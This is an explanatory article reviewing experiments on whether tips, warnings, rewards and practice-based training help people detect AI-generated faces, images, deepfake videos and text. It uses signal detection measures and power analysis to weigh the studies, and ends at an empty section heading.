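# Does media-literacy training or detection advice help people spot AI-generated media?

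## What does detection advice teach, and how is its effect measured?

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to pass for a real one. Universities, regulators and newsrooms publish guides to spotting deepfakes. Most of these guides give detection advice, which is a list of signs to look for, such as a malformed hand or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Training adds worked examples, practice, feedback or an instructor. A list of signs can be accurate and still not help people spot deepfakes, so researchers have run experiments on both advice and training.

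Supporters of teaching AI literacy (the knowledge and skills needed to use and judge AI systems and their output) hold that spotting fakes is a learnable skill, and the case for putting it into school curricula depends on this being true. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 45 people trained improved. Skeptics see effects that are small or that fade. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes an experiment in which even super-recognizers, people with exceptional ability to recognize faces, only slightly outperformed ordinary participants. Gilbert concludes that people cannot easily learn to spot AI faces. The two sides overlap, since Amy Dawel and James Dunn, the psychologists who explained the super-recognizer result to the press, also co-wrote the training study.

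The human-rights organization WITNESS argued in *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) that the media should stop promoting "spot with your eyes" solutions because they leave all the responsibility with the public. It still said media literacy was as necessary as ever.

### What the guides tell people to look for

One widely copied list of detection advice comes from the MIT Media Lab's *Detect DeepFakes* page, which grew out of a competition that awarded $1,000,000 to the builders of the best deepfake-detecting software. The MIT researchers were more interested in how people detect deepfakes. They hypothesized that people would get better at spotting fakes by seeing them and trying to identify them, so they put thousands of the competition's videos on a public website.

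All eight points on their list concern the face. Viewers should look at the face as a whole, then at the cheeks and forehead, where the skin may be too smooth or too wrinkly, or may look older or younger than the hair and eyes. Shadows around the eyes and eyebrows should fall where viewers would expect them, and glare on glasses should shift as the wearer moves. The remaining points cover facial hair, moles, blinking and lip movements. The list focuses on the face because, when it was written, high-end deepfakes were almost always facial transformations, in which software alters the face in existing footage. It is less useful for a video made entirely by a generator (the AI system that makes the image, video, speech or text), where even the street and bystanders are generated.

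Other institutions give much the same advice. The University of Miami's *Deepfakes* page repeats several of the MIT points almost word for word. *Deepfake trends and challenges*, from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, adds badly synced sound, gaps in the storyline or speech, and blurring around the mouth, eyes and neck. eSafety says these signs help with "lower-tech" fakes. It advises people who are in doubt to ask whether this person would plausibly say or do this in that place at that time.

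MIT Media Lab now presents its list as an excerpt from "a couple years ago" and points readers to a newer guide from Northwestern University, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024). The guide covers still images from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. These models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues made 138 such images, took nine more from social media, and added 42 real photographs for comparison. They sort the telltale errors, or artifacts, into five categories, and for each they also show real photographs that could arouse the same suspicion.

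| Category | Example in an AI-made image | Innocent look-alike in a real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A couple's fingers merge into one | Low resolution makes Joe Biden's eyes look hollow |
| Stylistic | Skin looks waxy or glossy | Fashion photographs show flawless skin |
| Functional | A staircase has a different number of steps on either side of a man | A marble staircase of 1574 in a Florence church has a baffling design |
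| Physical | A man in short sleeves has a long-sleeved reflection | A fisheye security camera bends straight lines |
| Sociocultural | Mourners wear bathing suits at a funeral | A man really did pose with wild bears |

The guide is most useful as a method for searching a picture. Kamali and colleagues suggest starting with the hands if they are visible, then following each limb to see whether it disappears or joins someone else's body, then zooming in on small faces, clothing and lettering. A candid group shot has more places for errors to show than a close-up portrait with a blurred background, and low resolution hides errors in both. Because no single sign is conclusive, they tell readers to look for several, and they allow three verdicts: AI-generated, authentic, or too ambiguous to know.

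### Signs that have weakened

The 2024 guide already showed some of its own advice going out of date. Kamali and colleagues used three generators to make images of a girl in a Northwestern sweatshirt. Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, distorted the letters. Stable Diffusion 3 only dropped the "H". Midjourney V6 spelled the name correctly, and the only clue left was a font that seemed odd for a sweatshirt.

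Lettering has since become an even weaker sign of AI generation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed the image generators available on 1 October 2026 and found developers advertising readable text in many languages, along with posters and document-style pages. Some tools also look up real landmarks and logos on the web, so an image of an invented event can have an accurate background. Others let the user repair one region of a picture at a time, so a forger can find and remove the flaws a viewer would look for. These descriptions come mostly from the vendors, and Wu and colleagues caution that how well the tools render text still depends on the script, font size and layout.

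According to Gilbert, several giveaways in faces and bodies are also far less common now: distorted teeth, glasses that merge into the face, badly attached ears and backgrounds that bleed into hair. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* in July 2026 adds distorted fingers and unnatural eyes. Automatic detectors face the same difficulty. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which tests them on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, describes the artifacts in current images as "much weaker".

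A six-fingered hand is still a reason to suspect an image, but a normal hand is no longer good evidence that the image is real. One contributor to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) recalls watching an experienced fact-checker declare an AI-made image authentic because the hand in it was perfect.

Some researchers no longer teach people to look for glitches. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a software update or a different prompt can make a glitch disappear, whereas generators that learn from millions of faces tend to produce faces close to the average. Dawel's team instead directs people to six overall qualities. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. This advice may stay useful for longer, but the evidence so far covers only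 StyleGAN, a family of face generators older than today's commercial image tools. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training also helps people spot other AI faces.

### The standard experiment

Most tests of such advice follow one plan, and Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, offer a clear example. They recruited 454 people, largely through Reddit and Facebook, and split them at random. One group read detection strategies from the MIT list and the other read nothing. Everyone then watched 20 ten-second clips, ten real and ten deepfakes, and answered "real" or "deepfake" for each. All of them knew beforehand that exactly half the clips were fake. (The two groups scored about the same.)

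Random assignment matters because people who seek out a guide may already be better than average at spotting fakes. When chance decides who reads the guide, any difference between the groups comes from the advice or from luck. The untaught group also shows how well people do without help. The test includes real clips because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by calling everything fake.

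Researchers vary how they test detection. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic faces, which are photo-like pictures of people who do not exist. In one version of the test, participants saw a single face for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". In another, they saw two faces side by side and picked out the synthetic one. Being generally suspicious doesn't help in the side-by-side version, because one of the two faces is always real.

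Another option is to teach everyone and compare their judgments before and after, but the second batch of images may be easier. To address this, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, divided their images into sets A and B. Half the analysts judged A before the lesson and B after it, while the other half did the reverse, so the researchers could compare taught and untaught judgments of the same images. They found a gain from the lesson, which was built on the Northwestern guide.

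All these experiments measure how well people judge by looking, which is only part of what the better guides recommend. Participants who must choose between "real" and "fake" cannot answer "too ambiguous to know", which is a valid answer in the Northwestern guide. eSafety's question about context also helps little when the clip shows an unknown paid performer talking in a room, as Somoray and Miller's clips did.

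### Why accuracy can mislead

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all items that a person classifies correctly. Accuracy reflects both the hit rate, which is the share of AI-made items the person correctly calls AI-made, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of real items the person wrongly calls AI-made. When half the items are real, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of real items the person accepts as real. A lesson can therefore raise one and lower the other while barely changing accuracy.

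In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), people who took a short training session scored 2.79 percentage points higher than an untrained group. The training seemed to make people better at catching synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones, which left only a small overall gain.

Researchers separate the two effects using two measures from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. The impressions from real pictures form a bell curve, and those from AI-generated pictures form a second, overlapping curve higher on the scale. The viewer picks a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. A lesson can move the curves apart, so that the viewer gets better at telling real from fake, or it can just lower the cut-off, so that the viewer calls more pictures fake, including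 real ones.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves. Response bias, written c, says where the cut-off sits relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

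Suppose a participant catches 60% of the fakes before a lesson and wrongly doubts 20% of the real pictures. Since z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84, d′ is about 1.10. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of the lesson.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After, more suspicious | 75% | 35% | 70% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
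| After, better at telling apart | 75% | 20% | 77.5% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

In both outcomes the participant catches 75% of the fakes, so a study that tested people only on fakes would report the same 15-point improvement. In the first outcome, however, the false alarm rate also rises by 15 points. Accuracy is unchanged, d′ falls slightly, and c shifts from a bias towards "real" to a bias towards "fake". The participant has learned only to say "fake" more often. Only the second outcome, in which false alarms stay at 20% and d′ rises to 1.52, is a real gain.

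Extra suspicion doesn't change accuracy in this example because half the pictures are fake, so each additional hit offsets one additional false alarm. Few people encounter fakes at that rate. Suppose the same participant scrolls through 1,000 pictures, of which 40 are AI-made. Before the lesson, they catch 24 fakes and doubt 192 real photographs. After becoming more suspicious, they catch 30 fakes and doubt 336 real photographs. That is six more fakes caught but 144 more real photographs doubted, and their accuracy falls from about 79% to about 65%.

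## Do tips, a few examples, warnings or rewards help?

Researchers have tested several ways to help people spot AI-made media that take a few minutes at most: a warning, a small payment, a page of tips or a handful of labelled fakes. Most found no reliable gain in accuracy. The fakes in these tests came from generators that existed by about 2021, so they are older than what people see today.

### Warnings and rewards

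People might miss deepfakes because they aren't trying very hard. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested this on 210 people, most of them British. Everyone watched 16 clips of about ten seconds, half of them deepfakes, and could replay each as often as they liked. The clips came from the same detection competition as the MIT videos, and were drawn from the 3,000 that were hardest for software to classify.

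A control group of 74 people went straight to the clips. Another 64 first read a passage about the harm deepfakes can do and answered a question on it. The remaining 72 could earn £3 if their answer to one clip, drawn at random at the end, was correct, so each correct answer was worth about 19 pence on average.

In the study by Köbis and colleagues, the control group got 9.11 of the 16 clips right on average, the group that read the warning 9.34 and the paid group 9.24. Differences at least that large would occur about three times in four even if neither treatment had any effect (p = 0.76). Overall accuracy was 57.6%. Participants identified 40.2% of the fake clips and mistook 24.9% of the real ones for fakes. They called 67.4% of all clips real, although they had been told that half were fake and had to answer a question about this before starting. Fourteen people called every clip real.

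They conclude that people lack the ability to spot deepfakes, not the motivation. The evidence about motivation is weaker than it looks. In all three groups, most people rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, and neither the passage nor the money raised it. The experiment therefore shows that people who are already trying do poorly, but not what happens when someone who was scrolling idly starts to pay attention.

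A warning attached to particular videos might work better than a general account of the dangers. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 UK residents clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Two groups got no warning. One saw five real clips, and the other saw four real clips and a polished deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the all-real group and 32.9% of the deepfake group said yes.

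A third group learned beforehand that at least one of their five clips was a deepfake and had to say which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, while 45% flagged more than one clip.

The 21.6% figure understates how well viewers could spot the deepfake, because it counts only those who were right about all five clips. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Among people who flagged just one clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. We also can't tell from the experiment how much the warning helped, because the unwarned groups answered a different question. The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to flag several clips.

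In the unwarned groups, people who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd than those who hadn't. This gap was not significantly different when a deepfake was present. Knowing that deepfakes exist seems to have made people more suspicious, but no better at detecting them.

### Written tips

In the experiment by Somoray and Miller, reading ten detection strategies from the MIT Media Lab did not significantly improve accuracy. People who read them classified 61% of the clips correctly, compared with 60% for people who didn't (p = 0.115). Both groups felt about 74% sure of each answer, and both guessed afterwards that they had got only about half the clips right.

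Some people shared detection tips in the comments under the recruitment posts, where members of the untaught group could have read them. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, therefore repeated the test with the same clips and tips, this time recruiting 391 people through a student participation scheme, the researchers' professional networks and referrals from participants. The untaught group scored 61% and the group with tips scored 60%, so leaked tips are unlikely to explain the first result.

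Still images give a more interesting picture. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from a pool of 50 real photographs and 50 synthetic faces made with StyleGAN2. The researchers took whatever the generator produced, without weeding out the bad ones. They split participants at random into four groups:

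- The control group ranked greeting messages, to fill the time that the others spent learning.
- A second group looked at 20 synthetic faces labelled as such.
- A third read a list of ten tell-tale features, such as mismatched earrings or distorted text, each with two example pictures.
- A fourth read the same list and also saw a short reminder of it under every face in the test.

The last two columns below apply the formulas for d′ and c to the group averages, so they are approximate.

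| Group | People | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72 | 51.8% | 31.6% | 59.7% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Labelled examples | 65 | 62.0% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Advice once | 82 | 62.3% | 34.2% | 64.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 61 | 69.1% | 39.5% | 64.3% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the pattern of answers did. The groups that got help caught more synthetic faces and also judged more real ones to be fake. Bray and colleagues suggest that people given advice simply called more pictures fake. That explanation fits the labelled-examples group well, since its hit rate rose by ten points and its false alarm rate by nine, leaving d′ almost unchanged. It fits the two advice groups less well, because their hits rose by more than their false alarms. They became more suspicious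 and, if the averages are a fair guide, slightly better at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

### Tips and examples for readers

AI-written text lacks visual clues such as hands and shadows. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether stories, local news articles and recipes were written by humans or by GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Each person read five passages. Untrained readers were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Other untrained readers were right 57.9% of the time when the AI text came from the older GPT-2.

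The researchers then tried three short lessons on new readers. In the first, readers got detailed instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. In the second, they guessed the source of three example passages and saw the right answer with an explanation after each guess. In the third, they saw a human and a machine passage side by side, both written from the same prompt, and guessed which was the machine's before seeing the answer.

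| Lesson | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Detailed instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Annotated examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% |
| Paired examples | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% |

Only the annotated examples produced a statistically significant gain, and only when Clark and colleagues pooled all the texts. The gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone. The comparison also has a weakness, because the untrained readers came from an earlier run of the experiment and readers were not randomly assigned to get a lesson.

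Still, the annotated examples seem to have helped readers tell the texts apart, not just made them more suspicious. Readers who had seen the examples caught 45% to 53% of the machine texts, depending on the kind, compared with 34% to 37% for untrained readers. They seem to have mislabeled human texts only a few percentage points more often. They also cited content more often and form, such as spelling or style, less often. In a sample of comments from untrained readers, 47% of the reasons concerned form and 25% concerned content, compared with 33% and 50% after the examples. But 55% accuracy is still far too low to be useful to a teacher or an editor.

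### What the null results rule out

When researchers report no significant difference, the advice may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

Take Somoray and Miller, with 454 people in two groups of roughly 227. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far that difference would wander by luck alone, is then

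13 × √(1/227 + 1/227) ≈ 1.2 points.

The significance test was one-tailed, so it could detect only a gain. To count as significant, the observed difference had to exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 2 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gain would have to be about 3 points (0.84 standard errors above that threshold), which is 0.6 of a clip on a 20-clip test.

So the experiment is good evidence that reading the tips doesn't produce a gain of five or ten points, but it was too small to reliably detect a gain of one or two. The 2.79-point gain that Rehman, Meier and colleagues measured after a short training session would have fallen just below the 3-point threshold. Somoray and Miller would have needed about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain.

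Holmes and colleagues repeated the experiment, which narrows the estimate further. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gain of about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.3 to 2.4 points. Even a three-point gain looks unlikely for this list and these clips.

The other null results are less precise. With 210 people in three groups, Köbis and colleagues had 80% power to detect a gain of about five points, assuming the warning and the reward worked equally well. They estimated gains of 1.5 points for the warning and 0.8 for the reward, but both confidence intervals extend to about 5 points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

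Of these experiments, the faces experiment is the most likely to have missed a real effect. Bray and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, which, given their spread of scores, means a difference of about seven points between people who got the written advice and people who didn't. Pooling the two advice groups and comparing them with the other two gives a gap of about four points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.5. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, and picking a promising one afterwards makes false positives more likely. But a later experiment by Geissler and colleagues found that written tips improved people's detection of AI-made images, so a small real benefit here would not be surprising.

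### Why the tips did so little

Part of the explanation may be that the clips had few visible flaws for the tips to help people find. Somoray and Miller chose deepfakes that earlier research had rated difficult or very difficult to detect. Nobody in their clips wore glasses, so the tip about glare on the lenses was useless. Viewers in other studies have done much better with other clips. *Is this real?*, a comparison of human and machine detection, reports accuracy ranging from 58% to 89% across studies of deepfake video, and accuracy in the tip and reward experiments was at the bottom of that range.

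People notice more flaws in lower-quality fakes. The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) describes an experiment in which viewers commented freely on face-swapped videos. They mentioned artifacts in 83% of the lower-quality videos and 44% of the high-quality ones. This may also help explain why advice looks a little more promising for the StyleGAN2 faces, which nobody had screened for flaws.

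People who were given tips seem to have used them. When Holmes and colleagues asked participants afterwards how they had done the task, the two groups described quite different methods. Of those given tips, 16% mentioned skin in general, compared with 1% of those without tips, and 21% mentioned eye movements such as blinking, compared with 10%. Those without tips more often mentioned body movement (25% against 6%), the voice (11% against under 1%) and gut feeling (10% against under 1%). Body language is a poor guide to this kind of deepfake because the software alters only the face.

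The contrast between the two groups' answers is probably exaggerated, because the researchers asked the group with tips which tips had helped most, but asked the others only what strategy they had used. Even so, people are unlikely to have ignored the tips. They seem to have changed what they looked for but scored the same as the group without tips, which is stronger evidence against the tips than if nobody had read them.

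A second, smaller experiment by Holmes and colleagues suggests why. They fitted 32 people with eye-tracking glasses and showed them ten clips, with no tips. On an average clip, viewers' gaze settled about 11 times on the eyes, six times on the mouth and fewer than twice on the body. So people look at the face without being told to. Viewers judged 65% of clips correctly on average, and the experiment found no link between where they looked and their accuracy, although with 32 people it could have detected only a strong one. Holmes and colleagues think future advice should move attention away from the eyes and towards the edge of the face and mismatches between face and body, but they have not tested this.

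Some tips also fail because real media have the same flaws. Bray and colleagues asked participants to explain every answer, so the researchers could see how well each tell-tale feature worked. The most common reason for calling a face fake was "accessories don't make sense", but participants gave it for real faces almost as often as for synthetic ones. They cited strange clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but were usually right when they did. A shorter list of features might have worked better than the full ten. In their review, Somoray and colleagues found the same problem with video, where blemishes in genuine footage lead people to call it fake.

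Tips may fall short because they don't give people practice. Someone who has read that deepfake skin may look "too smooth" still doesn't know how smooth is too smooth, and a list gives them no feedback when they misjudge it. Somoray and Miller also suggested this, and proposed adding practice clips with immediate feedback. The text experiment offers some support, since the only lesson that produced a significant gain had readers guess and then see the answer. But the paired examples also included guessing and answers, and readers who got those did not improve significantly. Three rounds may be too few; later experiments gave readers much more practice.

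Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies found in searches up to December 2023. They describe the results of interventions as mixed, so the review can't settle whether interventions help. It excluded wholly synthetic faces, and so leaves out the StyleGAN experiments. None of the experiments it included retested people later.

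## Does practice with feedback or an instructor help more?

Experiments with practice, feedback or a live instructor have mostly found gains, but their size varies widely. One five-minute lesson only brought typical viewers up to chance, while an hour of practice doubled accuracy. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not reliably better than guessing. When people had some kind of help, the average was 65.1%. But that help included AI assistance and deepfakes with exaggerated artifacts as well as training, so the pooled figure doesn't show how much training contributes.

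### Five minutes on visible flaws

Gray and colleagues showed people six flawed synthetic faces and explained what was wrong with each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that looked odd where it met the face. People then judged ten faces, learning after each answer whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again. The lesson took about five minutes. In the test, they judged new faces, half of them real and half generated by StyleGAN3.

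| Viewers | Lesson | People | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 61 | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Typical | Yes | 70 | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers | No | 63 | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers | Yes | 76 | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Untrained typical viewers caught only 31% of the synthetic faces. Their average d′ and c imply that they called about 46% of the real faces fake, a higher rate than for synthetic faces. Trained typical viewers caught 51% of the synthetic faces and still called close to half of the real ones fake. Training helped, because hits rose much more than false alarms, but these viewers still did no better than chance. Trained super-recognizers did clearly better than chance, catching 64% of the synthetic faces. By the same calculation, they called a little over a third of the real ones fake, about as many as untrained super-recognizers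 did.

Guessing produces a d′ of about zero, so people in a group that scores reliably below zero are seeing some difference between real and synthetic faces but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) called this effect "AI hyperrealism". They suggested that synthetic faces look more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and that people take these qualities as signs of a real person.

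A little feedback might produce a quick gain just by showing people that they have the labels backwards. Someone with a d′ of −0.49 who reversed every answer would score +0.49 without noticing anything new. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, a conference abstract, reports that most observers were highly sensitive to the difference between real and AI faces, but that whether they labeled them correctly depended on their general ability to recognize objects.

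Gray and colleagues also ran the side-by-side test, where being more suspicious of every face can't raise a viewer's score. Typical viewers picked the synthetic face 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it. For super-recognizers, the figures were 54% and 64%. In the single-face test, typical viewers' hit rate was more than ten points higher with the lesson for 47 of the 80 synthetic faces, so the gain did not depend on a few badly made images.

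The main weakness is that the trained and untrained people were separate samples, recruited for different experiments, and were not randomly assigned to training. Greater natural ability is unlikely to explain the super-recognizers' gain, because the trained ones scored slightly lower on some of the screening tests. But trained viewers took longer over each face. Trained typical viewers averaged 3.0 seconds, and untrained ones averaged 1.6. Some of the benefit may have come from looking longer, which the researchers could have checked by telling another group only to slow down.

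### An hour with labelled faces

Dawel and colleagues gave people far more practice, having 45 participants rate faces on the six overall qualities, such as symmetry and memorability, that distinguish AI faces from real ones. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes six blocks of 96 trials, or 576 in all. Participants learned whether each face was real or AI-generated before rating it. The researchers never told them that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical or less memorable, so they had to work that out from the labels and their own ratings.

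The tests before and after training used faces that did not appear in the training. In one test, participants saw two real faces and one AI face and had to pick the AI one, so guessing would be right a third of the time. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Several people came close to 100%, and participants also became faster.

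Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 40% on this test corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, and 80% to about 1.65. That is a rise of about 1.4, compared with 0.4 for typical viewers in the five-minute lesson. As in the side-by-side test, people can't raise their score just by being more suspicious, but the test also gives no false alarm rate. Someone checking a single dating profile has no real faces to compare it with and must decide how suspicious to be before judging it fake.

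The researchers also ran a separate test–retest study, which ruled out the possibility that people improved simply because they had taken the test before. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training with new participants, and it worked just as well online as in person. The size of the gain is less certain. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin quotes the laboratory's director, Jim Tanaka, as saying that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in under an hour. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 40% to 80%, though Tanaka may have meant a different test. His colleague Eric Mah says the Canadian participants improved "just as much" as the Australian ones.

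It is also unclear which part of the training worked. Participants rated overall qualities, but they also saw hundreds of correctly labelled faces. According to Yildirim, the researchers only "speculate" that attention to overall impressions made the difference. To find out, they would need a second group that saw the same labelled faces but rated something irrelevant or looked for artifacts.

DISCERN-AI, a shorter program from the University of Southampton, combines practice with explanation. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a session of 15 to 20 minutes in three parts:

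- People learn about qualities that mislead them. A well-proportioned, familiar-looking face seems human but is more likely to be AI-generated, while a memorable face is more likely to be real.
- They learn about clues they tend to overlook, such as a highly polished image.
- They learn to ignore things that don't help, such as smooth skin or a smile.

Under the University of Southampton's project plan, people would guess whether each face is real and then see the right answer. Each block of practice would focus on one feature.

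*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, 2024) tested the program in four experiments with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. The first compared people before and after the lesson, and the others compared those who took it with those who did a control task. In every experiment, untrained people scored below chance and trained people scored above it. The university says that hits rose and false alarms fell, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement.

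Computer models trained on the same cues reached 94% accuracy, higher than the trainees. The cues evidently contain more information than people learned to use in 20 minutes, at least for StyleGAN2 faces.

### A live lesson for intelligence analysts

Lessons about faces don't help with pictures of other things. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, cite this case to show why people who act on images need to judge them well. They tested a lesson on 32 US government analysts in 2024, using pictures of people in a wide range of scenes.

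An expert taught the 30-minute lesson remotely, using 50 images from diffusion models and seven real photographs. The lesson followed the Northwestern guide, which three of the same researchers had helped write. The expert paused to let analysts try the method on new examples and warned them not to rely on any single sign. The real photographs had flaws, such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it, with up to 30 minutes for each set.

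Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a baseline of 72%. They attribute most of this gain to real images, for which they report a 14.2-point increase. But the calculation behind both figures does not isolate the effect of the lesson.

The analysts who judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it went from 72% to 73%. Those who judged B first went from 68% to 78%. The reported gain of 9 points is the second group's 10-point improvement minus the first group's 1-point improvement. Both groups took the lesson, so the subtraction cancels whatever it added equally to both, and the result mainly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

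The design does allow a better comparison, between judgments of the same images made with and without instruction. The figures below come from the paper's rounded regression results, so they could be off by about a point.

| Images | Set A, untaught | Set A, taught | Set B, untaught | Set B, taught | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
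| AI-generated | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

In this comparison, the lesson still helped, but by less, and mostly with AI-generated images. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages over the two orders, is consistent with the smaller estimate. The analysts' ability to tell the images apart (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c fell by 0.12, a shift towards answering "AI-generated" that was not statistically significant. There is no sign that they became worse at recognizing real images. The paper also reports a gain of nearly 40 points for portraits, but that figure comes from the same kind of subtraction and is not a reliable measure of the lesson's effect.

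Every analyst took the lesson midway, so some of the gain could have come from having already judged 40 images. Practice alone probably did little, because the program moved on after each answer without showing whether it was right. A comparison group that took a break instead of the lesson would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The experiment also can't separate the instructor's effect from that of the slides.

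The analysts' comments suggest that they used what they had learned. Before the lesson, they tended to write comments like "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one noted that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Those with no experience in digital forensics improved most, by 9.2 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for those with more than a year of experience. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference may be due to chance.

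### Should training focus on artifacts or overall impressions?

Dawel and colleagues argue that relying on overall impressions of a face will keep working longer than looking for artifacts, which a software update can remove. Dawel also said, in a press release quoted by Scientific American, that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. On this account, developers can fix teeth and earrings without changing generators' tendency to produce faces close to the average.

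Other experiments support part of the argument. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that super-recognizers outperformed a typical sample by 15% at telling AI faces from real ones, and that they seem to know that AI faces are more average. Gray and colleagues' results also suggest that super-recognizers don't succeed by noticing artifacts. A lesson on artifacts helped them about as much as it helped others, when it should have helped them less if they already relied on artifacts. This is a reason to teach both methods, since people who already use other clues can still benefit from learning about artifacts.

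Dawel and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that training people to identify artifacts "has proven largely ineffective". Gray's and Kamali's lessons both taught people about artifacts, and both seem to have improved sensitivity. Artifact-based experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Geissler and colleagues also found gains. Dawel's participants improved much more, but they had 576 labelled trials, while Gray's had ten. Nobody has yet compared the two methods with the same amount of practice. But Geissler and colleagues found that practice with feedback alone did not help.

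The argument about durability also has a weak point, because a fraudster who can discard a face with a bad ear can also discard one that looks too perfect, or ask for a crooked nose and a scar. Dawel and colleagues accept that the clues may change with other generators. How convincing an AI face looks also depends partly on what people compare it with. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, observers more often mistook the same AI faces for real when the real face beside them matched in race and gender.

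For now, the choice depends on the picture. In a close-up portrait with no visible flaws, a viewer may have only overall impressions to judge by. A crowded scene has hands, shadows and lettering to check, and the symmetry of one small face is little help.

### Readers and listeners

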